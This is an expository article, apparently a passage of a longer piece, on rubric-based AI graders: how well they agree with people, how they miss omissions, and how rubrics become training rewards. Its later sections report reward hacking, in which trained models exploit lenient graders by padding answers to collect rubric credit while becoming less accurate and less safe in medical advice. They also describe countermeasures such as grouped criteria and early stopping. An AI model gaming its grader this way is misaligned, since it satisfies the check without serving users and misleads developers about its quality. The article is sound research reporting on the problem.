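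Older models seem to benefit more from judging each criterion in a separate call. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B check whether answers followed instructions. When the models judged all the criteria in one call, their rank correlation with people was only 0.17, because they tended to answer "yes" to everything. With separate calls, it rose to about 0.45. Separate calls also helped in most of the paper's comparisons on school essays, but by much less. Rao and Callison-Burch's models reason before they answer, which may help them judge each criterion separately even in a single call.

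Huynh and colleagues also found that grading on separate criteria did not consistently match human grades better than giving one overall score. Adding examples and context improved agreement more reliably, at least when GPT-4o graded essays. For instance, its agreement with people about word choice rose from 0.44 with all the criteria in one call to 0.55 with separate calls, examples and context. Han and Kim cite similar results from a study of research tasks, in which concrete examples improved grading but letting a model expand the criteria made it worse.

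A grader can agree closely with people on a criterion without having judged that criterion. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports that when models graded language learners' writing, their overall scores sometimes tracked people's scores for one aspect better than the models' own scores for that aspect did. People's scores for different aspects tend to rise and fall together, so scores based on a general impression can look like a detailed assessment.

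### Weighing several criteria when the answer is known

Other tests use known answers instead of human agreement. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) used 620 pairs of responses to questions in areas such as mathematics, programming and law, with reliable labels for which response was better.

In the direct method, the grader gave each answer one score. In the structured method, the grader compared the importance of each pair of criteria on a scale from 1 to 9, and a program turned these comparisons into weights. The researchers also combined the two methods' scores.

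| Grader (scores from 1 to 10) | Direct score | Direct and structured scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

Structure helped the weaker graders most and did nothing for the strongest. He and colleagues suggest that capable models may already weigh several criteria when they give one score. This fits the data, but the experiment doesn't show that the criteria themselves caused the gain. The combined method involves more judgments than the direct one, so averaging several direct scores might have achieved some of the same improvement. Weighted criteria also produce finer scores, which broke a tie between direct scores in one of the paper's examples.

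### Trees and scales

A rubric can also arrange its criteria in a tree, with specific criteria under broader headings. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared trees with flat lists at three stages of grading.

When a model wrote the rubric as a tree, it covered slightly more of the experts' criteria than when it wrote a flat list. Coverage was 57.4% with a tree and 56.8% with a flat list according to one AI grader, and 43.9% and 41.1% according to another. The researchers allowed the same number of calls for both, but they averaged the scores of the separate flat lists instead of merging the lists. A merged list would probably have covered more, so the tree's small advantage may not be real.

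The researchers then edited good answers to break particular criteria, so that the correct verdicts were known. A grader counted as right only if it found all the broken criteria and no others. When the broken criteria fell under several headings, one grader was right 23.9% of the time when it checked each criterion in a flat list. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when it first chose which headings to look under, because it never checked the criteria under the headings it skipped. It did best, at 28.2%, when it checked every criterion and also saw the headings above it. The three methods ranked in the same order for a second grader, with smaller gaps. Headings therefore seem useful as context, but using them to decide which criteria to check seems risky.

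Combining the final scores through the tree didn't help. Flat totals matched the labelled preference about 73% of the time with both graders, while tree totals matched it 72.6% of the time with one grader and 71.3% with the other.

The evidence on scales doesn't favour yes-or-no items over graded ones either. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that models agreed with people no less when criteria had more than two levels. Replacing one human rater with a model left group agreement no lower on 91 of its 103 criteria for student answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, of three numerical scales, models matched people most closely on 0 to 5 and least closely on 0 to 10. But in He and colleagues' tests with known answers, direct scoring from 1 to 10 was slightly more accurate than from 1 to 5 for three of the four graders.

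The best scale may depend on the quality being judged. In a pilot of rating scales for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), human raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers settled on a yes-or-no question for reasonableness, and used a five-point scale for how closely two replies matched in content.

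### How splitting criteria can hide omissions

A popular way to make a grader more careful is to have it split an answer into claims and check each one. Like span-level comments, this can miss an omission because there is no text to check.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with graders that compared answers with a reference. Half of the answers were copies of the reference, and the others contained only half of its points. The grader had to call the shorter ones "partially supported", so the target was checkable. On questions that need several answers because they are ambiguous, accuracy depended heavily on which text the grader split up:

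| What the grader split into claims | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (holistic judgment with a rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it split each answer into claims and checked them, because every claim it checked was true. It recognised 87% when it instead split the reference into points and looked for each one in the answer. On questions about common misconceptions, where wrong answers contain a false claim, splitting the answer did as well as a holistic judgment or slightly better.

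Splitting the reference did well partly because it checks each point in the reference, which is almost how Zhang constructed the labels. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard, splitting the answer was more accurate than holistic judgment for every grader. So the more accurate method depends on how complete an answer needs to be.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in medical notes that AI wrote from recorded consultations. They planted single errors in notes and tested eight AI grader designs. The graders scored a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. For omissions, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, adding criteria and taking votes did not make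 the graders usable for finding omissions.

AI graders caught more omissions when they listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. A system that checked the facts separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from requiring a definite verdict on each. Both methods still missed most of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to AI graders.

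A rubric question is easier for a model to check when it names a specific fact ("Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?") than when it is general ("Is the note complete?"). *Thomson* (2026) describes a grader for legal answers that draws its criteria from the correct answer to each question and checks separately for wrong and missing content. The grader matched the judgments of four legal experts better than a single overall score did, though the developers tested their own method. Both approaches need a source of facts, which isn't always available.

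### Turning rubric scores into rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding. For medical advice or essays, a rubric can take the place of that check. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward:

reward = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

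Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights, and a total below 0 counts as 0. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In the chest-pain example, A earns 3/5 = 0.6 and B earns 4/5 = 0.8, so training would push the model towards B.

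In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write that Viswanathan and colleagues showed in 2025 that checklist rewards outperform reward models that give one overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric rewards bring sizeable gains over untrained models, but also shows that a simpler method, training a model to imitate example answers from a public collection of rubrics, can match many of those gains.

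| | Untrained | Rubric rewards | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests, smaller model | 39.2 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| Average of seven tests, larger model | 44.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Difficult science questions, smaller model | 41.1 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| Difficult science questions, larger model | 42.9 | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| Medical exam questions, smaller model | 65.2 | 62.6 | 59.5 |
| Medical exam questions, larger model | 69.0 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

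The science and medical exam questions have known answers, so results on them don't depend on an AI grader's preferences. On the science questions, rubric rewards clearly helped, while imitation made the model worse. On the medical questions, neither method beat the untrained model. Across all seven tests, imitation did nearly as well as rubric rewards.

### Learning to satisfy the rubric

AI graders can be fairly accurate on individual criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the grader used in training agreed with two of the paper's authors on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. Overall judgments can be less reliable. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI graders and three experts judged whether training had improved research plans, and the AI graders' majority vote matched the experts' in only 69.2% of 100 cases. Even occasional errors are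 more serious when a grader is used in training, because the model learns to write more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a model with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger AI models whether the trained model deserved the credit it had newly gained for each criterion. They counted the credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

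| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
| New credit that was wrong, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| New credit that was wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of a specific claim. Criteria that each require one explicit statement might prevent some of these mistakes.

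A better grader solved only part of the problem. After training with the strong grader, AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including things, so the model had learned to include more.

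*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal and argues that it results largely from adding up the criteria. In the smaller of its two models, the score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on doctor-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI grader, not doctors, assigned both scores. In one case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", and the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

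The researchers could see the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

Length wasn't the main cause. The trained model wrote four times as much as before, but cutting its answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged. The problem also doesn't occur in every domain. Without a rubric, two AI judges both preferred the trained model to the untrained one in writing and everyday conversation, but they disagreed about which was better in science.

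### Making rubrics harder to game

One remedy is to stop easy criteria from compensating for a missed important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the chest-pain example, the three emergency criteria might form one group and the two informational ones another. A then earns 3/5 for completing the emergency group. B earns 2/5 because it doesn't mention an ambulance and so gets no credit for that group.

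The method, called ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points with ProRubric, but raised it by 0.3 when points were simply added up.

| Smaller model, medical questions | Rubric score | Doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
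| Trained with added-up criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric improved both scores compared with ordinary adding, but the model still did much worse on the doctors' criteria than it had before training. The researchers point out that the untrained model did well on those criteria partly by giving cautious answers that failed most of the rubric. Even so, a developer who cares most about safe advice might prefer the untrained model.

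Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40%. So an overall score informed by a rubric may be a better reward than the sum of scores for each criterion. An overall score also worked better than a sum when people marked errors in translations before scoring them.

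Other methods change the rubric before or during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step. This should make it harder for the model to exploit one badly worded item, but it can't add a consideration that the rubric left out. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise the criteria and adjust their weights during training, while keeping the original requirements. This could help protect against new ways of exploiting the rubric, if whatever detects the errors can recognise them. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

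A developer can also stop training before gaming does too much damage. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak grader, performance on a separate health test peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. The researchers found a useful signal in how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it would give if shown the rubric. This measure correlated with the stronger models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the best point. However, those scores used the same rubric as the training, so the measure may not reveal that the rubric omits something important.

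Criteria kept out of training can reveal such omissions, as the doctors' criteria did. They are most useful if developers look at them rarely, because a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on these criteria will gradually fit the model to them too.
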